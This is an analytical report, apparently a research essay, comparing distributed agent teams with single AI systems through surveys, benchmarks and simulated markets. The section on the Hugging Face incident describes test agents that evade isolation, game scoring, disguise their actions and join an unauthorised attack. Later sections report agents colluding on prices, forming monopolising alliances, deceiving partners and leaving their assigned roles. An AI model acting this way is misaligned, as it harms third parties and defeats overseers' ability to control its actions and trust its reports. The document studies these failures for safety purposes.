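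This matters because many safety plans depend on taking some action before AI gains a particular ability. A government might intend to require strict security before any system can carry out advanced biological research. With a single model, it can at least try to test for the ability before release. But a patchwork of systems might gain the ability when a small firm publishes a better orchestrator, and the firm may not know that it has crossed a threshold in anyone's safety plan.

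People would also disagree about what counts as part of the system. If a network of agents hires a human technician to run an experiment, including her overstates what the software can do alone, but leaving her out misses something the network can do.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that overseers watch for clusters of agents that grow unusually capable. An evaluator could also test the whole network without mapping it, by posting difficult jobs on the market and checking whether they get done. But a failed job would show only that the network didn't succeed that week with the orchestrators then available.

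Single models have a milder version of the same problem. Better scaffolding can reveal abilities that evaluators missed, and people argue about whether a given model counts as generally intelligent. But an evaluator can keep an exact copy of a single model and test it again later, which nobody can do with a market.

### How experts rated the two dangers

A large survey allows a rough comparison of the two worries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

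Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant knowledge. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Power centralisation was among the five most severe risks in the survey. Experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Multi-agent risks, which the survey defined to include conflict, collusion and cascading failures, were outside the top five. If organisations and governments instead made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates were 11% for power centralisation and between 5% and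 10% for multi-agent risks.

These ratings support the advocates of distribution less than they appear to. The experts seem more worried about concentrated power than about groups of agents, but different people rated the two risks, and nobody asked them to compare a distributed system with an integrated one. A distributed system can also concentrate power. One expert considered multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk, so some of the harm they cause may appear in the ratings for cyberattacks or dangerous capabilities.

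The probabilities should also be treated with caution. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

The experts' written comments show the disagreement better than the averages. One worried less about a sudden leap by the first AGI than about many capable agents working together faster than people could supervise them. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of agents and be unable to switch them off when something went wrong. A third thought the next five years would bring many narrow agents with many small misalignments, and therefore expected less extreme outcomes than a single superintelligence might produce. That is a good argument for distribution, but it holds only if the small failures stay separate,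 because a shared cause of failure can combine them into a large one.

The survey also asked experts who should deal with each risk. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, nobody may end up responsible. They note that the dispute over whether companies supplying computing power or data should answer for multi-agent risks is largely about values, and more evidence won't settle it. A world with more agents and owners would have more disputes of this kind.

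### The attack on Hugging Face

Eight months after the survey ended, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and tried to make each one work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

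The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could pass. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The attack began on 11 July, more than two days after the first message on the board. METR found that agents joined it even though they recognised it was outside their assignment.

The agents also organised themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, though nobody at OpenAI had made it an orchestrator, and other agents passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. The group reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. Penalties aimed at one agent at a time would do little to deter an agent willing to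 do that.

This is good evidence for part of the critics' case. The group had abilities that its members lacked, and people could not have measured those abilities by testing each agent alone. The isolation also failed, even though one company controlled the whole environment. A market's boundary would have to hold against agents from many companies that, unlike these agents, would be allowed to talk to each other.

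However, the incident doesn't show that safe agents can form an unsafe group. Many of these agents were already trying to cheat before they found the message board, and meeting the others helped them do it. People already worry that training for results produces this kind of behaviour. The agents were also copies of a few strong general models, not the limited specialists that Drexler had in mind, and OpenAI hadn't given them defined roles or interfaces for working together. Someone who favours legible parts could reasonably say that the incident didn't test that design.

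The investigation that followed gives the critics another argument. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They could reconstruct much of what happened because one company had run all the agents and kept the records. If the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 200 firms, investigators would have had to find those firms and persuade each to hand over its logs, possibly under different countries' laws.

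According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that for a thorough inquiry, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A developer that trains and runs its own models can provide all of this, but a firm that rents a model to power its agent doesn't have the training data.

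Even with one developer, the investigators' view was incomplete. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data also omitted a small part of the communication. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI made no unmarked cuts important to the conclusions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

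The messages were mostly readable, which is encouraging for people who want to supervise groups of agents by reading what they send each other. But the investigators read them weeks after the attack. To prevent an attack, an overseer would have to notice the first few messages among the traffic of tens of thousands of agents and recognize them as the start of one.

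## What modular designs cost

Developers who could build either kind of system will compare them on performance, price and speed, regardless of their effects on safety. Most arguments about how much a modular design hurts competitiveness have relied on history, such as the bitter lesson, or on guesses about what companies will do. Researchers have since tested the same models alone and in teams on the same tasks, and the results answer at least part of that question.

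### One agent against a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Google and MIT, is the most detailed of these comparisons. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from small ones like GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

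Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, three agents work without communicating, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents, reads their results and can assign more, for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also message each other. Every design used the same tools and task instructions.

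The centralised team is closest to the arrangement in the financial report example. These are its average success rates next to those of a single agent:

| Test | Tasks | One agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 50 | 35% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 100 | 32% | 32% |
| WorkBench (office jobs such as email and scheduling) | 100 | 63% | 62% |
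| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 20 | 52% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 20 | 34% | 28% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 100 | 57% | 28% |

In relative terms, the gain in finance is 81% and the loss on PlanCraft is 50%. Independent teams did worse still on PlanCraft, scoring 17%. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent at browsing (scoring 35%) and office work (66%). The average change across all the teams and tests was −0.3%, which obscures the large differences between them.

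The agents' records show why the results differ so much. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and examined neither in depth. The team gave regulatory news to one agent, filings to another and the effects on the business to a third, and the orchestrator combined their findings. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and crafted the wall. The team gave unnecessary jobs to two of its three agents, assigning one to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

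A sensible engineer wouldn't divide the PlanCraft task, and a good orchestrator could give all of it to one agent. The result therefore overstates what developers would lose with a flexible distributed system. It is a better guide to what they would lose if a rule required them to divide every task.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. A team then has fewer failures to fix, but coordinating it takes as much effort as before. The rule fitted 94% of the combinations of model and test on the software and command-line tasks. However, the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. When the analysis accounts for there being only six tests, the term for how extra agents interact with the single agent's score is no longer significant ($p = 0.105$). The term that remains significant mainly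 shows that systems score higher on tests where single agents also score higher.

Three newer models followed the same pattern at browsing. GPT-5.2 found 45% of the answers alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's tasks. But people will also attempt harder tasks, at which a single agent still usually fails, and these could well include the most dangerous uses of AI.

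### Errors and extra work

To make the comparison fair, Kim and colleagues gave single agents more steps to match a team's total budget. The paper describes this both as matching the number of steps and as matching the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. Neither description fits all the results. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task and single agents 7.2. Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token, even though the two designs had almost the same average success rate on the four larger tests (46.6% and 46.3%). If they had used equal numbers of tokens, their successes per token would have been almost equal too. The teams probably used more computing power, so the table may understate their disadvantages.

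The paper's figures for errors are easy to misread. It reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones, where a single agent scores 1. A team can't fail 17 times as often as a single agent that already fails about half the time. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the text the agents wrote. For final results, the paper uses

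$$A = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

where $E$ is the share of tasks that a system fails. On the four larger tests, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, which makes $A$ about 1.18. The paper puts the usual range at 1.1 to 1.3.

Factual errors rose by 4.6% in independent teams, where answers go into the result unchecked. Designs in which agents or an orchestrator check the work cut factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in finance, where numbers are easy to verify. Hybrid teams, however, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. These failures included misread messages and conflicts over who does what.

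This gives some support to passing work through a checkpoint. But the checkers were looking for honest mistakes, and an agent trying to hide something would be harder to catch.

### What happens as teams grow

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, but their prompts gave them different personalities and areas of expertise. They took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and the first agent then gave the team's answer.

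With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as teams grew. One version of the test used filler text to keep the length of the conversation constant, so that long inputs couldn't explain the decline. In that version, teams running Qwen2.5-72B got 61% of abstract algebra questions right with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The smaller models got worse as the team grew.

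The curve is less certain than it sounds. Each subject had 17 questions, run three times, so those percentages represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The paper also claims an inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent, so its definition partly assumes the initial rise. The models date from 2024. The claim that adding agents eventually hurts performance is more convincing, because it also held for most subjects when the researchers switched to a system in which agents debate.

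The cost in tokens follows from the design. If each message is $L$ tokens long, the second speaker reads $L$ tokens, the third reads $2L$, and so on. With $n$ agents and three rounds there are $3n$ messages, so the agents read

$$L\bigl(0 + 1 + \dots + (3n-1)\bigr) = \frac{3n(3n-1)}{2}\,L$$

tokens in total. Five agents read $105L$ and ten read $435L$, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the cost. (Ten is beyond the range the study tested.) Kim and colleagues fitted a slightly gentler curve to the number of turns in their own teams,

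$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724},$$

which about triples between five and ten agents.

Reading grows with the square of the number of agents because every agent reads every message. If each agent read only the message before its own, five agents would read $14L$ and ten would read $29L$, so the total reading would only roughly double. Drexler recommended a similar restriction for safety reasons, since he wanted people to control what information reaches each service. Restricting agents could therefore make a large team much cheaper to run. It could also make the team worse at its job, because the agent that parses company filings would never see the news story that explains a strange revenue figure.

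One conversation from the study shows that agents can miss mistakes even when their messages are easy to read. Three agents had to find which numbers from 0 to 4 make $x^5 + 3x^3 + x^2 + 2x$ divisible by 5. They confirmed 0 and ruled out 1. One agent then tested 2 in the wrong polynomial, nobody tested 3 or 4, and another agent announced that 0 was the only solution, although 4 also works. The conversation was in plain English, and a person could have found the mistake in a minute, but the agents missed it and congratulated each other on their thorough analysis.

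### Folding a team into one agent

If coordination adds so much overhead, a developer might prefer one agent that can play every role. Li (2026) tried this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by replacing agents with skills, each a short description of a job plus instructions for doing it. For example, one team solved maths problems with an agent to break the problem down, one to calculate and one to verify. Li turned these roles into three skills, and the model worked through them in labelled sections within a single call.

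Both versions ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The single agent scored 92% on school maths, against the team's 94%, and 88% on questions that require combining several facts, against the team's 84%. Both scored 100% on a coding test, but the scoring only checked that the code was valid Python, not that it worked. On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. Most of the saving came from not repeating the task and the earlier work to each agent.

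The method stopped working well when there were many skills to choose from. Li tested how often GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o picked the right skill from libraries of different sizes. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to around 20% with 200. For a library of $N$ skills, it roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + (N/\kappa)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accuracy with a small library, $\kappa$ is the size at which accuracy falls by half, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the decline is. For GPT-4o-mini, $\kappa$ was about 92.

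Similar skills caused many of the errors. The models always chose correctly among 20 clearly different skills, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30% when the 20 included pairs such as "calculate the sum" and "compute the average". Li's early results suggest that choosing a category first and then a skill within it helps.

This limit doesn't obviously favour teams. An orchestrator choosing among 200 agents has the same problem, and so does a buyer in an agent market. Newer models may also be much better at choosing.

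Li's list of teams that can't be converted into a single agent matters more for safety. The method requires agents that can work in sequence, share all their information and run on the same model, so it rules out agents that debate as opponents, answer independently, keep information private or use different models. These include many of the features that attract safety advocates to distributed systems. The AI critics Drexler describes, for example, keep no memory of earlier rounds, and checkers with different blind spots need different models. A developer who wants only the division of labour can get it from one agent at about half the price, but independent checks require paying for separate agents.

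The single agent in Li's experiment still writes its steps in labelled sections, so its output may be nearly as readable as the team's. But the whole answer comes from one call to the model, so a person or program can't stop the work between the calculation and the verification, or give the verifier less information than the solver.

### Whether cheap specialists make up the difference

The savings that Tomašev and colleagues expect from cheap specialised agents could outweigh the cost of coordination. If a team uses $k$ times as many tokens as a single agent and pays a fraction $r$ of the price per token, it is cheaper per task when

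$$kr < 1.$$

Kim and colleagues' figures for successes per token imply a $k$ of about 3 for a centralised team, so the team saves money if its models cost less than a third as much per token. Small models can easily be that much cheaper than large ones.

The cheaper team also has to succeed about as often, and the evidence on teams led by an orchestrator is discouraging. Kim and colleagues ran the browsing test with seven centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models. These teams averaged 12.6 percentage points below centralised teams that used only the stronger model. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the workers, the team found 19% of the answers, while an all-GPT-5 team found 34%. Mixed teams generally did better with the strong model as a worker than as the orchestrator.

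Debating teams did much better. One GPT-5 and two copies of GPT-5 nano found 51% of the answers, about the same as three copies of GPT-5. That suggests a team can replace some of its expensive members with cheap ones, as long as a strong one remains.

However, GPT-5 nano is a weaker general model that nobody had trained for browsing. The economic argument is about specialists, small models that have learned to do one job very well, and these might do better. The experiments are therefore evidence against giving hard work to weak models, but they don't test the full case for specialists.

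### The same model in two harnesses

A result from September 2026 seems to favour modular designs, because it shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000 in ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). The same model scored 99.9% for about $19,000 in a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

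The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ARC-AGI-3 score tripled when the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compression (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

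Switching from the standard harness to the adapter improved Astra's score more than any increase in reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the combinations of game and reasoning level that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

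The adapter gave Astra a better memory but didn't divide the work among several agents, so none of this is evidence for distributed agents. If anything, the result suggests why dividing work can be a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues argue that a single agent benefits from having its whole history in one place, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages. The adapter preserves more of the single agent's history.

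The result is also uncomfortable for people who want legible systems. An overseer can read notes written in words, but ARC Prize describes the reasoning state that the adapter preserves as opaque. Astra scored 37 points higher with the opaque memory, for over a quarter less money. This doesn't show that legibility lowers the score by 37 points, because the adapter changed at least two things at once. Compression alone might have produced much of the gain, and the standard notes might have left out useful information. A fairer test would give the model a compressed record of the same length that people could read. If the score stayed near 99.9%, that would show that making memory readable reduces performance very little.

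### What the comparisons leave out

Steering toward safer distributed systems would involve several costs, and these experiments measure mainly one of them. Let $P_{\text{best}}$ be the performance of the best system a developer could build with no restrictions. Let $P_{\text{single}}$ be that of the best single agent it could build while avoiding heavy training for results, $P_{\text{team}}$ that of a team built under the same training limits, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ that of the same team when its messages must stay readable and each agent has narrow permissions. The total loss is

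$$P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{safe}} = (P_{\text{best}} - P_{\text{single}}) + (P_{\text{single}} - P_{\text{team}}) + (P_{\text{team}} - P_{\text{safe}}).$$

Kim and colleagues' results are evidence about the middle term, the performance lost by dividing the work. This loss was strongly negative in finance, where the team did better, and strongly positive on PlanCraft, where it did worse.

The first term is what developers lose by limiting how they train the model. Cotton-Barratt's norm would require such limits, and Habryka expected companies to refuse them. The comparisons can't measure this loss because they used finished models and changed only the setup around them. Kim and colleagues also didn't train any team to get better results, so their estimate of what teams can achieve may be too low.

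The last term is the cost of keeping the agents legible and restricted. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, and the Fudan agents could read everything. Neither experiment gave agents narrow permissions or measured whether a person could follow what they were doing. This cost could be negative in places, since an agent with 20 tools may choose among them more reliably than one with 200, and an agent that reads less uses fewer tokens. It could also be large if agents often need a file they aren't allowed to open or have to wait for someone to approve the next step. Anthropic's screening software blocked very few of its agents' decisions, which suggests that some restrictions rarely interrupt an agent. But the blocking rate doesn't include the time and computing power needed to check every decision.

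People who mainly want legibility can avoid coordination overhead by using a single model in a hand-written loop, which has no other agents to coordinate with. The overhead mostly affects people who want separate agents for other reasons, such as independent checking or a market with many owners.

### How much developers might pay

Companies already spend a lot on extra computing when it improves results. Kim and colleagues cite an engineering post in which Anthropic reported a fifteenfold increase in token use for its multi-agent research system. In their experiments, the extra cost per task of a hybrid team ranged from about 0.8 cents for each percentage point of improvement with OpenAI's models to about 2.4 cents with Anthropic's.

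Those amounts are tiny compared with the cost of human work. An expert takes 15 to 30 minutes to answer a question in the finance test, which costs 15 to 30 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. Even at 2.4 cents a point, an improvement of 28 points would cost about 67 cents. A company that saves that much labour could pay for several times as many tokens with little effect on its savings.

A company would notice a fall in the success rate. If a safer design solved 28% of tasks instead of 57%, people would have to redo many more of them, and their wages would cost far more than the tokens. So developers may tolerate a design that costs three times as much to run more readily than one that fails twice as often. This is an inference from prices, not a measurement of what any company has agreed to give up for safety. Companies that pay for extra agents get better results for themselves, while much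 of the benefit of a safety restriction goes to other people. Competitors who skip the restriction can also undercut companies that adopt it.

Token use matters more when computing power is scarce. If a safer design tripled the tokens that each of Anthropic's 30,000 research agents needed, the same chips could run only about 10,000 agents. That would be a serious loss for a company racing to build the next model, even if each extra token cost almost nothing. The developers whose systems most worry safety advocates may therefore be the least willing to adopt such a design.

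How well teams perform compared with a single agent also varies between tasks, which limits what steering could achieve. Developers already have reason to use teams for finance, where they do much better, and encouragement probably won't be enough for tasks like PlanCraft, where they do much worse. Advocates would have the most influence over work like browsing, office tasks and fixing software, where the better team designs scored within about 10% of a single agent and the main drawback was the extra computing power they needed.

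## Whether market rules restrain AI agents

An agent market is safer than unregulated interaction between agents only if its rules change what the agents do. Tomašev and colleagues argued mostly from economics and experience with human markets, but AI agents may not respond to fees and fines as people and companies do. Researchers have started to test this in simulated markets and small teams of agents.

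### High prices without an agreement

Before anyone built agents on large language models, economists studied simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices in competition with each other (Calvano and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). The programs could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating, according to a summary in *Institutional AI*.

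The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Suppose the situation $s$ is the set of prices that sellers charged last week, and the action $a$ is the price to charge now. After each week, the program updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $s'$ is the new set of prices, $\alpha$ is how fast the program learns, and $\delta$ is how much weight it gives to future profit. Undercutting a rival raises $\pi$. But if the rival often cuts its own price in response, as in the earlier example of the two shops, the low profits that follow reduce the program's estimate for undercutting, and it stops doing it.

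An overseer can't catch this collusion by reading the agents' messages, because they don't send any. Collusion also weakens a scheme that relies on competition. A fee on careless work should put careless sellers at a disadvantage, but sellers who have stopped competing can pass the fee on to their customers. A more serious worry than high prices is that agents that learn not to compete on price might also be lenient when one has to check the other's work, though the pricing experiments didn't test that.

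*Institutional AI* notes that the effect also varies with the timing of moves and with what the programs can observe, and that some learning methods reach the competitive outcome when firms choose quantities instead of prices. It cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who suggest that some apparent collusion happens because programs haven't explored enough alternatives.

### Fines in a simulated market

The researchers who proposed a public "governance graph" of rules and penalties in *Institutional AI* tested it in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They borrowed a simulated market from Lin and colleagues (2024), in which two firms run by language models each decide how much of two products to make. The more they make of a product in total, the lower its price:

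$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

Each firm can make one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The firms can't send messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes on strategy. In every run Lin and colleagues did with these costs, the firms divided the market, with each taking over the product it could make more cheaply and mostly leaving the other to its rival.

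The new experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, a program monitored the market and enforced the rules. It started with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend persistent offenders. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing. Every round, each firm received a notice of its status and advice on how to improve it.

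The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depended on how far each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a benchmark in which each firm makes the most profitable choice given its rival's output.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

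Enforcement had a large effect, lowering the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules. The ban alone barely changed the average score, and the firms run by GPT-5 Mini scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

The 90 runs in each condition came from only six combinations of models, three with the same model running both firms and three with different ones. Enforcement lowered the score in all six. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance only about 3% of the time ($2/2^6$). The mixed pairs colluded about as much as the matched ones, so using different models didn't stop these firms from dividing a market, though it may help checkers catch each other's mistakes.

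The agents needed a lot of correcting. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or penalty. In one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid more than $3,000 by round 25 without earning any relief. The program suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 suspension requests because the misconduct hadn't lasted long enough.

### What the collusion score misses

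These results are good evidence that enforcement can change agents' behaviour when a written ban doesn't. They are weaker evidence that customers benefited, because the score measures how firms divide production, not what customers pay. The market is simple enough to work out some examples by hand. The output column below gives the low-cost firm's output of a product first, then its rival's.

| What the firms do | Output of each product | Price (dollars) | Profit per firm (dollars) | Score |
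|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 47 + 27 | 63.33 | 1,444 | No evidence |
| Divide the market completely | 60 + 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | Severe |
| Divide it but overproduce | 80 + 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | Severe |
| Both cut benchmark output by a fifth | 37 + 21 | 70.67 | 1,586 | No evidence |

The overproducing firms are a realistic case, since Lin and colleagues often saw a split of about 80 to 5. This case scores as severe collusion even though customers pay less than at the benchmark and the firms gain nothing. If both firms instead cut all their output by a fifth, customers pay more and the firms earn more, but the score stays at zero. This is because the score depends only on each firm's mix of products and its share of each market, and neither has changed.

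The enforcement program mostly watched for the same things. It also flagged firms that changed their output sharply in the same direction, which might catch a sudden joint cut but could miss a gradual one. The notices also included an instruction to diversify, so the agents may have learned to avoid being flagged without competing any harder. Total profit fell by 16% with enforcement, but that figure includes the fines.

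The experiment also does not separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the feedback. Firms under enforcement were told every round whether they were in trouble and what to do about it, while firms under the written ban saw the same fixed text each time. A fairer comparison would add a third group that gets the same notices but pays no fines.

The researchers' condition for deterrence is the same idea as the one behind a bond. If $p$ is the chance of a penalty, $S$ its size and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding, they need

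$$pS \ge \Delta\pi.$$

Dividing the market completely earns each firm about $356 extra a round. The lowest fine would take $630 of a firm's profit, so the program would have to penalise at least 56% of such rounds to make this unprofitable. With the highest fine, 20% would be enough. The simulated program had a big advantage because it had access to every firm's true output. Hua and colleagues' escrow checks caught as few as 16% of violations in one group of tasks. At that rate, even taking all of a firm's profit wouldn't deter collusion in this market.

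### Competition over scarce resources

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of failures in small groups of agents. Most conditions had only three to ten runs, so the failure rates are rough estimates.

In one test, three agents sold identical goods for ten rounds, and a run counted as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed high. The agents colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt encouraged long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient personality. The agents could message each other, so this is weaker evidence of silent collusion than the pricing programs provide.

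In another test, three agents each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but their shared processor was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other and use up all the cheap time, leaving the second without a turn. One agent gave its reason in its log as "Creating an ally". When promoting another agent cost 80 dollars, the alliance ended early and such monopolies became less common.

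However, the fee weakened the alliance but left the agents with only one finished job, compared with two without the fee. If they had kept to the original queue, all three would have completed their first stage by hour 18, but none could have afforded the second. It would be reasonable to prefer the fairer queue anyway, but a market designer would have to decide whether the fee was meant to make the queue fairer or to get more jobs finished.

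A badly designed penalty can also encourage the behaviour it should prevent. In a third test, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. If their requests added up to more than 20, the server gave an agent that had asked for $x$ only

$$x\left(\frac{20}{\text{total requests}}\right)^2.$$

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 and the others still ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8. Each agent gains by asking for more because the penalty for the excess falls on everyone, but if they all ask for 8, each gets only 2. Huang and colleagues found that telling agents to put the shared limit first helped somewhat, but the agents kept exceeding it. Charging each agent for its own excess would probably have worked better than any prompt.

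Penalties can also push agents out of their roles. In a simulated warehouse, one agent picked items from the shelves and another packed them. Each earned points for completed work and lost points while idle, and the packer often had nothing to pack. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, never did. The stronger model responded to the incentive, as advocates of markets would hope, but by ignoring the division of labour. Switching roles may have been useful in a warehouse but might not be in a hospital database, which is a reason to have software enforce an agent's permissions rather than leave them to its prompt.

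The remaining tests of competition involved private information. One agent could see a map and had to report the value of certain squares to a partner that couldn't. It was instructed to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. It gave false values in 72 of 128 reports (56%), often making a good square look mediocre so that it could take the square later. But the agent had the same incentive in every run, so the test can't show how many of the false reports were lies and how many were mistakes. In one false report, the agent described a hazard as a good square, which could only have hurt the team.

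In a bargaining test, a supplier that knew the buyer's maximum price captured up to 68% of the gains from the deal. Open market records that help overseers spot fraud could therefore hurt buyers by also showing sellers how much each buyer can pay.

### Errors that pass down the line

Other tests had three agents work in sequence to turn technical reports into advertisements. Only the first agent saw the report. It explained the report to the second, which drafted an advertisement for the third to polish. GPT-5 then rated how far the final text had drifted from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated), and average scores for the five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Most of the problems were omissions and exaggerations, such as leaving out a limit on when a product was waterproof. A single agent writing an advertisement might have exaggerated too, and without that comparison it's hard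 to say how much of the distortion the handoffs caused.

A test of unclear requests compared GPT-4o working alone with GPT-4o working as part of a travel or trading team. Alone, it asked the user what an ambiguous request meant, but in a team it never asked in any of the four scenarios. One team picked a Springfield without checking which one the user meant. Another placed a buy order when the request didn't say whether to buy or sell. Each agent had a narrow job, and none of those jobs included clarifying the request.

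A later paper by three of the Google DeepMind researchers proposes splitting a job into small contracts that are easy to check. But a contract to book a hotel in Springfield might pass every check and still be for the wrong Springfield. Showing every agent the original request might help, though overseers would lose some of the control over information that Drexler wanted them to have.

### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

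Groups of agents can also fail when they share a goal and have no reason to cheat. In a fact-checking test, seven agents relied on popular sources that repeated a false story, while three relied on specialist sources that corrected it. An eleventh agent, which read all their views, judged the story true in six of ten runs.

The most extreme result came from a medical team of five agents. One recommended the correct treatment and another, a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended the wrong one. An auditor and a summariser then decided on the treatment plan. When their prompts didn't mention the doctor's seniority, they chose the correct treatment in all ten runs. When the prompts described the doctor as highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can make mistakes.

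An agent market would be full of labels like this. Tomašev and colleagues want certificates for safe agents, and other proposals give agents with good records access to larger budgets. A certificate might make buyers more careful about whom they hire, but it might also lead the AI judge to check a certified agent's work less closely. One way to avoid this is to hide the worker's identity and record from the judge, though Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

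Adding a mediator had some success. Groups of three agents, representing communities with conflicting customs, had to plan a festival together. One of three groups came close to an agreement without a mediator, while all three did so within a few rounds when they had one. But the mediator also scored how close the agents were to agreeing, so it was in effect assessing its own work.

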